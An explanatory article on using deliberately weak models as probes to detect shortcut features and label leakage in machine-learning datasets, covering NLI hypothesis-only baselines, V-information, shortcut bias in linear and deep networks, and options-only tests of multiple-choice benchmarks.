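# Using small models as probes for shortcut features that leak answers in machine-learning datasets

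## What a small-model probe is and what it measures

A small-model probe is a deliberately weak machine-learning model that a researcher trains to predict the answers in a dataset from an input that should not be enough to determine them. If its predictions are much more accurate than guessing, something in that input gives the answers away. Researchers use probes to check datasets because a large system can do well on a leaky test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. A probe can be a classifier that does little more than count words, which takes only seconds to train on an ordinary processor.

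The best-known case comes from natural language inference (NLI). Given that one sentence (the premise) is true, a model must classify a second sentence (the hypothesis) as certainly true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or certainly false (contradiction). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,152 such pairs. Since the labels describe a relation between the two sentences, a model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing.

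In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained the fastText text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It predicted 67.0% of the SNLI test labels correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor that draws its premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres, the classifier reached 53.9% on genres that also appear in the training data and 52.3% on genres that do not. Always choosing the most common label gets about 35% on both. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

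FastText is a very limited model. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) describes how it looks up a vector for each word, averages the vectors, and passes the average to a linear classifier. The average can also include vectors for pairs of neighbouring words, but all other word order is lost. Such a model could hardly work out an entailment even if it were given the premise, so clever but legitimate reasoning cannot explain the 67%.

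### How the crowdworkers' task produced the cues

Bowman and colleagues collected the hypotheses from about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker received the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. This kept the labels balanced, and it also meant workers knew the label before writing each sentence.

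For the example "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the possible one, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one.

To find the words that gave labels away, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word *w* and each label *c*:

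$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The value is high when a word and a label occur together more often than expected from their separate frequencies. The researchers added 100 to the raw counts to keep very rare words from dominating the ranking.

The top words for each label suggest that workers were trying to finish a dull task quickly. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", and exact numbers with vague quantities such as "at least". Neutral hypotheses need a detail that the caption leaves open, so workers added adjectives ("tall", "sad"), superlatives ("favorite") or a reason beginning with "because". For contradictions, they used "nobody", "no" and "nothing", or said the people in the photo were sleeping, which contradicts nearly any activity. "Cat" also signals contradiction, probably because so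 many of the original photos show dogs.

Hypothesis length also leaks information about the label. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. The 67% score comes from many small writing habits. No single word explains much of it, because even the most predictive words are fairly rare.

Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the worked example primed the workers, since its true caption replaces dogs with animals and a field with the outdoors, and its neutral caption adds a purpose. Later evidence fits that suspicion. Proebsting and Poliak (*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, 2025) gave essentially the same instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and had them rewrite part of SNLI. In Mistral's version, the capitalised word "There", which opens the example's true caption, occurs 16,707 times, 99%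 of them in entailments. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly in contradictions.

The rewritten datasets leak more than the original. A hypothesis-only classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model much stronger than fastText, scored between 86% and 96% on them and 72% on SNLI. A simple word-frequency classifier with a ten-word vocabulary passed 60% on every machine-written version, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. The three language models that wrote these versions date from 2023, so the exact rates are weak evidence about text from current models. Still, the result makes it hard to blame the cues entirely on hurried crowdworkers, because writing a sentence for a label already known seems to be enough to produce them.

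### The same test on ten datasets

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the test more widely in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, on ten datasets of three kinds. In some, people had written hypotheses for a given label. In others, people had labelled existing sentence pairs, and the rest were converted automatically from datasets for other language tasks. The probe was a recurrent neural network, which processes the words of the hypothesis in order and is therefore much more capable than fastText. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the test sets, except for MultiNLI, where it gives accuracy on the development set because the test labels are not public.

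| Dataset | Origin | Hypothesis only | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | written for a label | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI (matched genres) | written for a label | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | converted | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | labelled pairs | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | labelled pairs | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ | converted | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| ADD-1 | labelled pairs | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | labelled pairs | 56.9 | 56.9 |
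| DPR | converted | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| MPE | labelled pairs | 42.4 | 42.4 |

The probe did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On SPR it also beat 80.6%, the best reported result for a model that saw both sentences. On the other four datasets it gave the same answer every time. The relative gains were largest on the two datasets where people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label, which fits the explanation about crowdworkers, but Poliak and colleagues see no clear rule linking how a dataset was built to how much it leaks.

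On SNLI, a network that uses word order scored only two points higher than one that mostly ignores it (69.0% against 67.0%), which suggests that most of the cue is in the choice of words.

Some leaks don't depend on telltale words. FN+, a dataset in which software replaced one word of a sentence with a supposed paraphrase, has few such words. But the bad paraphrases often broke the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations", so broken grammar became a sign that a hypothesis was not entailed. Poliak and colleagues read samples of hypotheses that the probe had labelled correctly. Of 50 labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with only 20% of 50 labelled as not entailed.

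### The terms

A **shortcut feature** is a property of the input that predicts the answer in a given dataset but isn't the evidence the task is meant to test. Grammar in FN+ and "nobody" in SNLI are examples. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) did much to popularize the word "shortcut" with *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, which describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to chance when the positions changed. An ordinary test set would not have exposed this, because people usually make one by randomly splitting a single collection, and the shortcut works equally well in both parts.

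**Label leakage** occurs when an input or an explanation contains information that gives the answer away. It is a little broader than a shortcut feature. The word "nobody" is one of many shortcut features through which SNLI hypotheses leak their labels, but an explanation that ends by restating the correct answer also leaks the label, without any statistical quirk.

A **partial-input baseline** is a model trained and tested with part of each example hidden, such as the question or the image. *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey by Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), describes its purpose as checking that a correct prediction requires every part of the input. The practice has since spread beyond sentence pairs. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026), a study of medical image models, reports that researchers now use such baselines to measure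 how much of an image-and-text benchmark a model can solve without the image. It also reports that on medical multiple-choice benchmarks, models given only the text reach most of the accuracy they get with the full input.

A **small-model probe** is a deliberately weak model trained to predict the answer from an input that should not be enough to determine it. Many partial-input baselines are small-model probes, but many others use models too strong to qualify, such as a language model with billions of parameters that is not shown the image. A fastText classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses is both a partial-input baseline and a small-model probe. So is the random forest (a vote among many simple decision trees) in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025). Without visual input, it scored 43.0% on VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about videos, where guessing the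 most frequent answer for each question type gives 34.0%.

One possible confusion needs clearing up, because the word "probe" has an older and commoner use. An **activation probe** is a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes on its way to an output. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews the method. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a linear activation probe computes

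$$\hat{y}=g(W h_\ell+b)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$, $W$ and $b$ are the weights that training adjusts, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. Its success tells a researcher that the network's activations contain some property in readable form, though not that the network makes use of it. A small-model probe reads the data instead. Its success is a fact about the dataset, and there need not be any larger network in the picture.

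### From the score to the conclusion

The argument from a probe's success to a flaw in the dataset has four steps.

1. The task makes the hidden part necessary. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is false of a photo of dogs in a field and true of a photo of dogs on a sofa, so the hypothesis cannot settle its own label.
2. A model trained without the hidden part predicts the labels of new examples better than the best constant guess.
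3. Memorised training examples do not help with new ones, provided the two sets do not overlap. So there is a statistical relation between the visible input and the label that holds across the dataset.
4. Nothing in the task accounts for that relation, so it comes from the way people built or sampled the data. The visible input carries an unintended cue.

The first step is the most likely to fail. SPR, on which the probe did so well, includes hypotheses about whether a participant in an event was sentient. The probe correctly accepted that "experts" were sentient and correctly rejected the same claim about "the campaign". Anyone who knows what the words mean could do that without the premise. Poliak and colleagues therefore treat this as a different kind of bias, and "not strictly wrong" as language understanding. The score still shows that many SPR examples do not test inference from a premise,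 which is a flaw in the dataset. The remedy is to write hypotheses that depend on their premises, rather than to look for suspicious words. Earlier researchers on textual entailment had already noticed the problem, and some excluded hypotheses that state plain facts about the world, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

Schlegel and colleagues point out that an above-chance score suggests a cue exists but does not show which one, and that a score near chance does not prove the data are free of such cues.

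Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into an easy part, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a hard part, which it had not. They then tested three leading large models of the time on each part, giving them both sentences. The best model, DIIN, scored 86.5% on the whole test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The other two showed the same gap. This strongly suggests that the models relied on the cues, although a cue can exist in a dataset without a given model using it, and the examples that fastText misclassified may be harder for other reasons too.

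### Measuring the leak in bits

Accuracy is a poor measure for comparing leaks across datasets because baselines differ. The probe scores 69.0% on SNLI, against a baseline of 34.3%, and 86.6% on SPR, against a baseline of 65.4%, so it is not obvious which dataset leaks more. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) provides a better measure, which is how much an input reduces uncertainty about the answer for a particular class of models, written $\mathcal{V}$. The class might be all linear classifiers over word counts, or all the models one can get by fine-tuning BERT.

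Each model $f$ in the class takes an input $x$, or an empty input $\varnothing$, and returns a probability for every possible answer. The penalty for an example is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer $y$. Full confidence in the correct answer costs 0 bits, a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one quarter costs 2. The **V-entropy** of the answer is the lowest average penalty that any model in the class can reach without an input, and the conditional V-entropy is the lowest it can reach with one:

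$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big]$$

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data and "inf" the lowest attainable value. **V-information** is the difference between the two, or how much this class of models can reduce its uncertainty about the answer by seeing the input:

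$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

The theory requires that, for any prediction a model in the class can make, the class also contains a model that makes that prediction for every input. It is then always possible to ignore the input, so V-information is never negative. It is zero when the input and the answer are independent, regardless of label balance. A conditional version measures how much information one input adds to another.

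Take a dataset with two equally likely labels. Without an input, the best any model can do is to give each label a probability of one half, so the V-entropy is 1 bit. Suppose that the best probe in the class gives a probability of 0.8 to one of the labels on every example, and that this label is correct 80% of the time. Such a probe is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its success rate. Its average penalty is

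$$-0.8\log_2 0.8-0.2\log_2 0.2\approx 0.72\ \text{bits}$$

The input therefore holds $1-0.72=0.28$ bits about the label that this class of models can use.

Probes with the same accuracy can capture different amounts of information. Suppose a probe assigns 100% probability to the correct label on 60% of the examples and 50% to each label on the other 40%. It also gets 80% right, since it is right on half of the remainder. Its average penalty is 0.4 bits, which leaves 0.6 bits of usable information, more than twice as much as a probe with the same accuracy that assigns 80% probability to its prediction on every example. A few obvious giveaways and a faint hint spread over the whole dataset can therefore produce the same accuracy.

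Overconfidence makes the V-information estimate too low. A probe that assigns 99% probability to each of its predictions but is right 80% of the time has an average log loss of about 1.34 bits, which would put the estimate at −0.34. The true value cannot be negative, so a negative estimate means that training has not found the best model in the class.

Researchers estimate the quantity by training one model on the real inputs and another on empty ones, then taking the difference between their average penalties on held-out examples. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) did this for SNLI with BERT. Three equally likely labels carry about 1.58 bits of uncertainty. With both sentences, BERT recovered between 1.06 and 1.31 bits, depending on the label. With the premise alone, it recovered almost nothing, as expected, since every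 premise comes with all three labels. With the hypothesis alone, it recovered between 0.55 and 0.59 bits, roughly half of what it recovered from both sentences.

*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) turned such measurements into pass-or-fail tests for datasets, with a tolerance of 0.01 bits. One test on SNLI hid every word except those shared by the premise and hypothesis. The T5 model still extracted 0.289 bits, compared with 0.969 from the full text, so SNLI failed the test.

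### Why the answer depends on the model

Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure in information theory, does not depend on a choice of model. Xu and colleagues show that it is the special case of V-information in which the model class contains every possible function, however hard to compute. They give the example of an encrypted message. Encryption removes no Shannon information, since someone with unlimited computing power could undo it. But a practical text classifier cannot tell the encrypted message from noise, so the message's V-information is close to zero. Decrypting the message creates usable information, even though no processing can increase Shannon information.

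An unlimited observer is of little use for auditing a dataset. Suppose that every hypothesis in a finite dataset is a different sentence. A lookup table can then give the correct label for every sentence, so the Shannon information between sentences and labels within that dataset is as high as it can be, whether or not the sentences contain any cue. An auditor wants to know whether a simple rule that carries over to new examples can recover the labels, and finding out requires limiting the rules the observer can use.

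V-information can change sharply with the limit on the models, as a small artificial dataset shows. The words "red" and "dog" each appear in half of the hypotheses, independently of one another, and the label is positive exactly when one appears without the other. Each word by itself occurs equally often with both labels. Logistic models over single words add up a weight for each word present and turn the sum into a probability. They get their lowest average penalty by ignoring both words and giving each label a probability of one half, so for that class the V-information is 0 bits. The rule "positive if at least one of the words appears" would still be right 75% of the time, but a logistic model that follows it is most confident when both words appear, which is where the rule is wrong, and the penalty there outweighs the gain elsewhere. With one more feature, for the two words appearing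 together, these models can get every label right with near certainty, which raises the V-information to 1 bit for the same data.

So a figure such as 0.28 bits means little unless we know which class of models it refers to. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) extends the idea of a limited observer, and tries to separate the structure that such an observer can learn from what only looks random to it. The older measure is already useful for auditing. If a larger class contains every model in a smaller one, and both can match the overall frequencies of the labels, the larger class can extract at least as much information about the labels from the input. Stronger models of this kind can therefore also use any leak that a weak probe finds, and the weak probe's figure, estimation error aside, is a lower limit on what they could extract.

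## Choosing what the probe sees and how weak it should be

With sentence pairs, choosing the input is simple because the tester can hide the premise and train the probe on the hypothesis. Most datasets have more parts. A visual question has an image, a question and a list of answer options, and a news article may come with a headline, a date and a subject label. The tester has to choose which parts to hide and what kind of model to train on the rest, and both choices affect what a high score means.

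### What to hide

The natural part of the input to hide from the probe is the part needed to do the task as intended. Before training the probe, it helps to write down what an informed person could infer from the rest of the input, because a good score may reflect those same inferences.

A hypothesis-only score above the baseline can come from traces left by the people who wrote the hypotheses, as in SNLI, or from general knowledge, as in SPR. Training a probe on the premise alone is a useful control. *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence* (Shao, 2026) reports that SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific text, scored about 60% on SNLI when trained on hypotheses alone and 34% when trained on premises alone. Since each premise appears with all three labels, a premise-only score well above a third would have pointed to a mistake in the audit.

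In multiple-choice tests, the probe usually gets only the answer options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, to pick the right option without the question. The table gives its percentage accuracy on items held out from training.

| Benchmark | Subject | Options only | Guessing |
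|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | common misconceptions | 83 | 50 |
| HellaSwag | how an everyday scene continues | 87 | 25 |
| GoldenSwag | a corrected subset of HellaSwag | 93 | 25 |
| MMLU | exam questions in many fields | 39 | 25 |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder MMLU with ten options | 41 | 10 |
| SuperGPQA | graduate-level questions | 34 | 10 |
| MMMU-Pro | questions about images (image also hidden) | 51 | 10 |

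The right options evidently differ from the wrong ones in ways that carry over to new items. Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro adds wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, and the probe did slightly better on it than on MMLU, even though the extra options made guessing much harder. But someone who knows the subject can also do well without seeing the question. An option saying that rabbits eat mice is wrong for nearly any question, and ruling it out takes some knowledge of biology.

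*MMGist* (2026) attributes models' success without the image to wording that leaves only one plausible answer and to general knowledge that makes the picture unnecessary. Given only the text, models answered 66.7% of the science-diagram questions in AI2D and 51.2% of the college-level image questions in MMMU. Training a model on part of a benchmark can help separate these two causes, which the figures combine. Before that training, the model relies on general knowledge and common test-taking tricks. Any improvement on the remaining questions comes mostly from regularities specific to the benchmark, though some may come from practice with the answer format.

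*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* reports that training on the test set without images raised a Qwen2-7B model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, which both use template-based questions. The model learned little on MMMU, yet with the image hidden, GPT-4o still gets 52.3% of that benchmark's multiple-choice items right. MMMU's main weakness therefore seems to be questions that knowledge alone can answer, and looking for suspicious phrases would not fix it.

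A probe for a visual question benchmark can be shown only the question or only the image. Some of these benchmarks mix answerable and unanswerable questions to test whether a model knows when to decline. Whether a question fits an image depends on both, so neither alone should reveal which questions are answerable. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) measures how much each one leaks by AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. On one part of the MM-UPD benchmark, the question text alone gave an AUC of 1.00 because the designers had made questions unanswerable by removing options or using stock wording. On one part of TUBench, the image alone gave 1.00 because masking had left visible traces. These classifiers were activation probes, which take a large model's internal activations as input, but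 hiding half of each example made them a test of the data.

Removing different parts of each item helps to locate a leak. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) tests each model on the full item, without the question, without the image, and with only the options. If a model scores almost as well with the options alone as with the question and options together, the leak is probably in the options, and rewriting the questions won't help much. Removing parts won't expose a cue that exists only in their combination.

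When the probe sees only the explanation, a high score is harder to interpret, because a good explanation should make the answer predictable. The probe may have picked up a closing phrase such as "so it must be B", or it may have relied on sound evidence. A very weak model is unlikely to have relied on the evidence. RORA, a method for scoring explanations, uses one such model, fastText, to look for leaks.

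**Metadata only.** In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular collection of 44,898 real and fake news articles. A classifier that received only the subject label, and none of the text, classified every test article correctly with a vocabulary of nine words, because the real articles all had one of two subject labels and the fake ones all had one of six others. Metadata can also predict an answer for good reasons. Intensive-care patients are sicker, so a ward label would predict severity in almost any hospital.

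A low metadata score doesn't show that the evidence affects accuracy either. Shao built an artificial version of HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, in which metadata alone was only 64% as accurate as the full system. Yet the full system's accuracy did not change when each question came with another question's evidence. Shao designed the dataset to behave this way and found no natural benchmark like it.

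### Why a weak model

If a model that cannot learn the intended reasoning still succeeds, it must be using a shortcut. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) applies this argument with the full input visible to the model. The "prior" is an initial suspicion of any trivial solution to a problem that people know to be hard.

They tested it on a version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the colour of each picture correlates with the digit. The weak model was softmax regression, which scores each digit with a weighted sum of the pixels and has no hidden layers. The strong model was ResNet-56, an image network with 56 layers. The table shows the proportion correct.

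| Trained on | Tested on | Softmax regression | ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain digits | plain digits | 0.908 | 0.996 |
| coloured digits | coloured digits | 0.970 | 0.999 |
| coloured digits | plain digits | 0.617 | 0.384 |

The weak model, softmax regression, scored 0.970 on coloured digits. Both it and the strong model did badly once the colour cue was gone, and the strong model's score fell further. The 0.970 would not have been alarming by itself, since softmax regression gets 0.908 on plain digits. A better warning is that the gap between the two models shrank from 0.088 on plain digits to 0.029 on coloured ones, but an auditor can see that only with a clean version of the data.

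A harder task makes the signal clearer. Dagaev and colleagues also took Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photos in 200 classes, and gave each class its own visual style. A network with a single four-channel convolutional layer scored 0.085 on the ordinary photos and 0.701 on the stylised ones. So small a network could not plausibly have learned to recognise 200 kinds of object. After training on stylised photos, both this network and a ten-layer one scored below 0.01 on ordinary photos.

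A weak network also helps to find the affected examples. In another experiment, the researchers drew a coloured line, three pixels long, in 30% of the training images for pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photos. They then tried to identify the marked images using only the probability that a trained network gave to the wrong class. They were right 91.5% of the time with the weak network's probabilities but 70.0% of the time with ResNet-56's, the same as always answering "no line". The larger network had presumably learned nearly all the training images, so its confidence no longer distinguished the marked ones.

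Dagaev and colleagues say that no simple procedure guarantees a probe of the right strength. On easy pairs of classes, such as frogs and ships, they suspect that even their small network learned real differences. In effect, they advise choosing a model so simple that, if it succeeded, you would doubt it had learned the real task, such as a one-layer network that classifies medical scans.

*Fairness is Not Flat* (2026) uses a network with no hidden layer to look for leaks, on the principle that leaks are linearly separable while true causal relationships in human behaviour need a more flexible model. This principle does not hold in general. A linear model can do fairly well on plain MNIST using legitimate evidence, and a linear model over single words cannot use the leak in the earlier example of "red" and "dog".

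Linear models have practical advantages too. Verma chose them because each word has one weight that an auditor can inspect and repeated runs give identical results. After removing the metadata, the news agency's name and the duplicate articles, Verma compared classifiers by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of fake articles a classifier catches with the share of its "fake" labels that are correct. Naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence, scored 0.956. The best linear classifier scored 0.991, and DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, scored 0.999. Word counts should not be enough to judge so accurately whether news is true.

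Verma then trained on some subjects and tested on others, keeping the share of fake articles the same. The linear classifier's F1 fell to 0.943 and DistilBERT's to 0.689. On LIAR, a separate dataset of fact-checked political statements, every model was close to guessing, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57. The extra capacity had mostly helped the models exploit the original collection's house styles more thoroughly.

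### Which cues a linear probe prefers

On both the digits and the news articles, the larger model's performance fell more than the weak model's when the data changed. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) offers a possible explanation. It distinguishes a feature's **predictivity** (how reliably it indicates the label) from its **availability** (how easily a model can extract it from the input).

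Their artificial datasets contain two features, a shortcut $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. Each has variance 1 and is centred on $+\mu$ for one label and $-\mu$ for the other. The predictivity of feature $i$ is the chance that its sign matches the label $y$:

$$\rho_i=\Pr\big(y=\mathrm{sign}(z_i)\big)=\tfrac12\left(1+\mathrm{erf}\frac{\mu_i}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

To control availability, the researchers multiply each feature by a factor $a_i$ before mixing the two into an input of 100 numbers:

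$$x=a_s z_s w_s+a_c z_c w_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions. Raising $a_s$ makes the shortcut more available without making it more reliable. Passing a feature through random nonlinear layers also changes its availability, by making it harder to recover. A trained model's shortcut bias is how much more its decisions follow the shortcut than the statistically best classifier's decisions do.

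Linear models showed little bias toward the more amplified feature. Adding one hidden layer with a ReLU or tanh nonlinearity was enough to create this bias, and it was stronger in deeper networks. With enough amplification, networks relied more on a shortcut than on the core feature, even though the shortcut was right less often.

For wide two-layer networks, Hermann and colleagues also derive this mathematically. In a linear network, sensitivity to the two features does not depend on which is louder. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the shortcut whenever

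$$a_s\mu_s>a_c\mu_c$$

Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%. Then $\mu_c\approx1.28$ and $\mu_s\approx1.04$, so amplifying the shortcut by a factor of about 1.24 is enough to make the model favour it. The result shows which feature the model prefers but little about how strongly, and the proof relies on several approximations. Experiments with real images are consistent with this result. When a ResNet-18 learned to classify birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds in unusual surroundings.

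A linear probe may therefore rank cues differently from the network it stands in for. For example, a set of medical images might contain a faint noise pattern from the scanner that predicts the label correctly 90% of the time and a wide coloured border that does so 85% of the time. A linear probe would tend to favour the noise, while a deep network would tend to favour the border. An auditor who trusted the probe's ranking and removed only the noise would leave in the cue the network uses most. In practice, most linear probes also have some bias against faint features, because they are trained with a penalty on large weights and faint features need large weights to have any effect.

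Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, find a different source of shortcut preference, and it affects linear networks too. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how much a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. For a very wide network, it splits what there is to learn into separate patterns, the eigenfunctions, and the network learns each at its own speed. After training for a time $t$ at learning rate $\eta$, the fraction of pattern $i$ still to be learned is

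$$e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the pattern's eigenvalue. Larger eigenvalues mean faster learning.

The analysis assumes that the data form clusters, most of which share a shortcut, as when 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water. Patterns that belong to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first. The shortcut also keeps more influence after training has finished. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the weight that a linear network ends up giving to cluster $k$ has the size

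$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sigma^2+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\lVert\mu_k\rVert$ the distance of its centre from the origin, and $\sigma^2$ the average variance within clusters. With $\lVert\mu_k\rVert=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, a cluster holding 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.64, and one holding 5% gets 0.17. If the variance shrinks to zero, both weights approach 1. Scatter within the clusters is thus what lets the majority dominate. Hermann and colleagues' proof assumes a small variance, which Lim and colleagues consider risky for real data.

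The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. A cue shared by most of the training examples is highly predictive there, which is enough to explain why a linear model relies on it. In Hermann and colleagues' setting, linear models have no additional bias towards features that are easy to extract. In experiments with ResNet-18, Lim and colleagues found that shortcuts were less predictive than the core features but aligned better with the patterns learned fastest, which is closer to Hermann and colleagues' account. The formula also gives auditors a reason to run the probe separately on smaller groups, such as each source or question type, since a cue confined to 5% of the data may barely affect a probe trained on all of it.

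### What a weak probe misses

We can conclude much less from a weak probe's low score than from a high one, because the cue may lie in a combination of words that the model cannot represent. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), an earlier report on the machine-written versions of SNLI, shows how much a stronger probe adds. Proebsting and Poliak trained Naive Bayes and BERT on the same hypotheses. They also read both sentences in 300 pairs from each dataset and recorded how often they agreed with the label. All figures are percentages.

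| Hypotheses written by | Naive Bayes | BERT | Researchers agreed with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (SNLI) | 64 | 72 | 92.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 85 | 91 | 89.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 86 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4 | 92 | 96 | 94.3 |

BERT scored four to eight points higher than Naive Bayes, but Naive Bayes alone would have been enough to show that all four datasets leak answers. BERT's advantage was sometimes larger when the training and test hypotheses came from different sources. After training on GPT-4's hypotheses, Naive Bayes scored 51% on SNLI and BERT scored 65%, perhaps because BERT can treat different words with similar meanings as the same cue. For other pairs of sources, BERT had no advantage.

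More surprisingly, the last column shows that on each machine-written dataset, BERT predicted the label without the premise slightly more often than the researchers agreed with that label after reading both sentences. Differences of two or three points mean little in samples of 300, but a classifier this accurate is probably detecting which kind of sentence the writer was asked for, even in some cases where the writer produced a different kind.

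A large model can also be a weak probe if it is prompted without fine-tuning. When Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B only MMLU-Pro's answer options, it got 23% right with prompting and 41% after fine-tuning. Prompting alone can miss shortcuts, as it did with GoldenSwag, a corrected version of HellaSwag. Prompted models did worse on GoldenSwag's options alone than on HellaSwag's, but a fine-tuned model did better, scoring 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

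When nothing is hidden, a weak model can mislead in the opposite direction. Shao measured whether labels depend on the evidence by giving each item another item's evidence and recording the loss of accuracy:

$$\Delta\mathrm{Evi}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{full}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{shuffled}}$$

On SNLI, where the evidence is the premise, logistic regression over weighted word counts gave −0.01, while BERT gave 0.37 and three other transformer models gave between 0.26 and 0.30. The logistic regression could not relate one sentence to the other, so changing the premise made no difference to it. Its near-zero result therefore doesn't show that the premises are irrelevant. A hypothesis-only test with too weak a model misses a flaw in the dataset, whereas a shuffling test with such a model can indicate a flaw that isn't there. Shao recommends starting with models that need little compute and repeating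 any near-zero result with stronger ones.

### When a strong model guesses the missing question

Strong models are a problem as probes because they may succeed by using abilities that the test is supposed to reward. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve language models only the answer options from three benchmarks. All did well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers then read 180 chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) from three of the models to see how they chose their answers.

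Some of the strategies were plainly shortcuts. One question, hidden from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was about exothermic reactions, and its answer choices were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The model correctly picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model got it wrong.

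Often, though, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options, or guessed the question and answered it. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model chose the right option and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. A chain of thought may not show how a model reached its answer, and some models may have seen the benchmark in training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger checked, among other things, that the chains mention cues planted in the options, and they treat the chains as soft evidence. They also note that word-counting models and BERT cannot express strategies such as guessing the question, which is a good argument for a weak probe.

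Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, turn the distinction into an automatic test for individual items:

1. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each reason from the options alone and choose an answer, and the majority wins. Single models gave noisier results.
2. The models also guess what the question was.
3. GPT-5 judges whether the guessed question means the same as the real one.
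4. If the answer is right and the guess is wrong, the item counts as having a shortcut.

One item offers a soda can alongside Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which would count against the item, or because it infers that the question is about recycling, which would not.

The correction makes a large difference on TruthfulQA. The models answered 83% of its items from the options alone, but BenchMarker flagged only 6% as having shortcuts. It flagged 12% of MMLU, 31% of HellaSwag and 34% of GoldenSwag. Like the fine-tuned probe's results, the last two figures indicate that GoldenSwag, the corrected version of HellaSwag, is no cleaner than the original.

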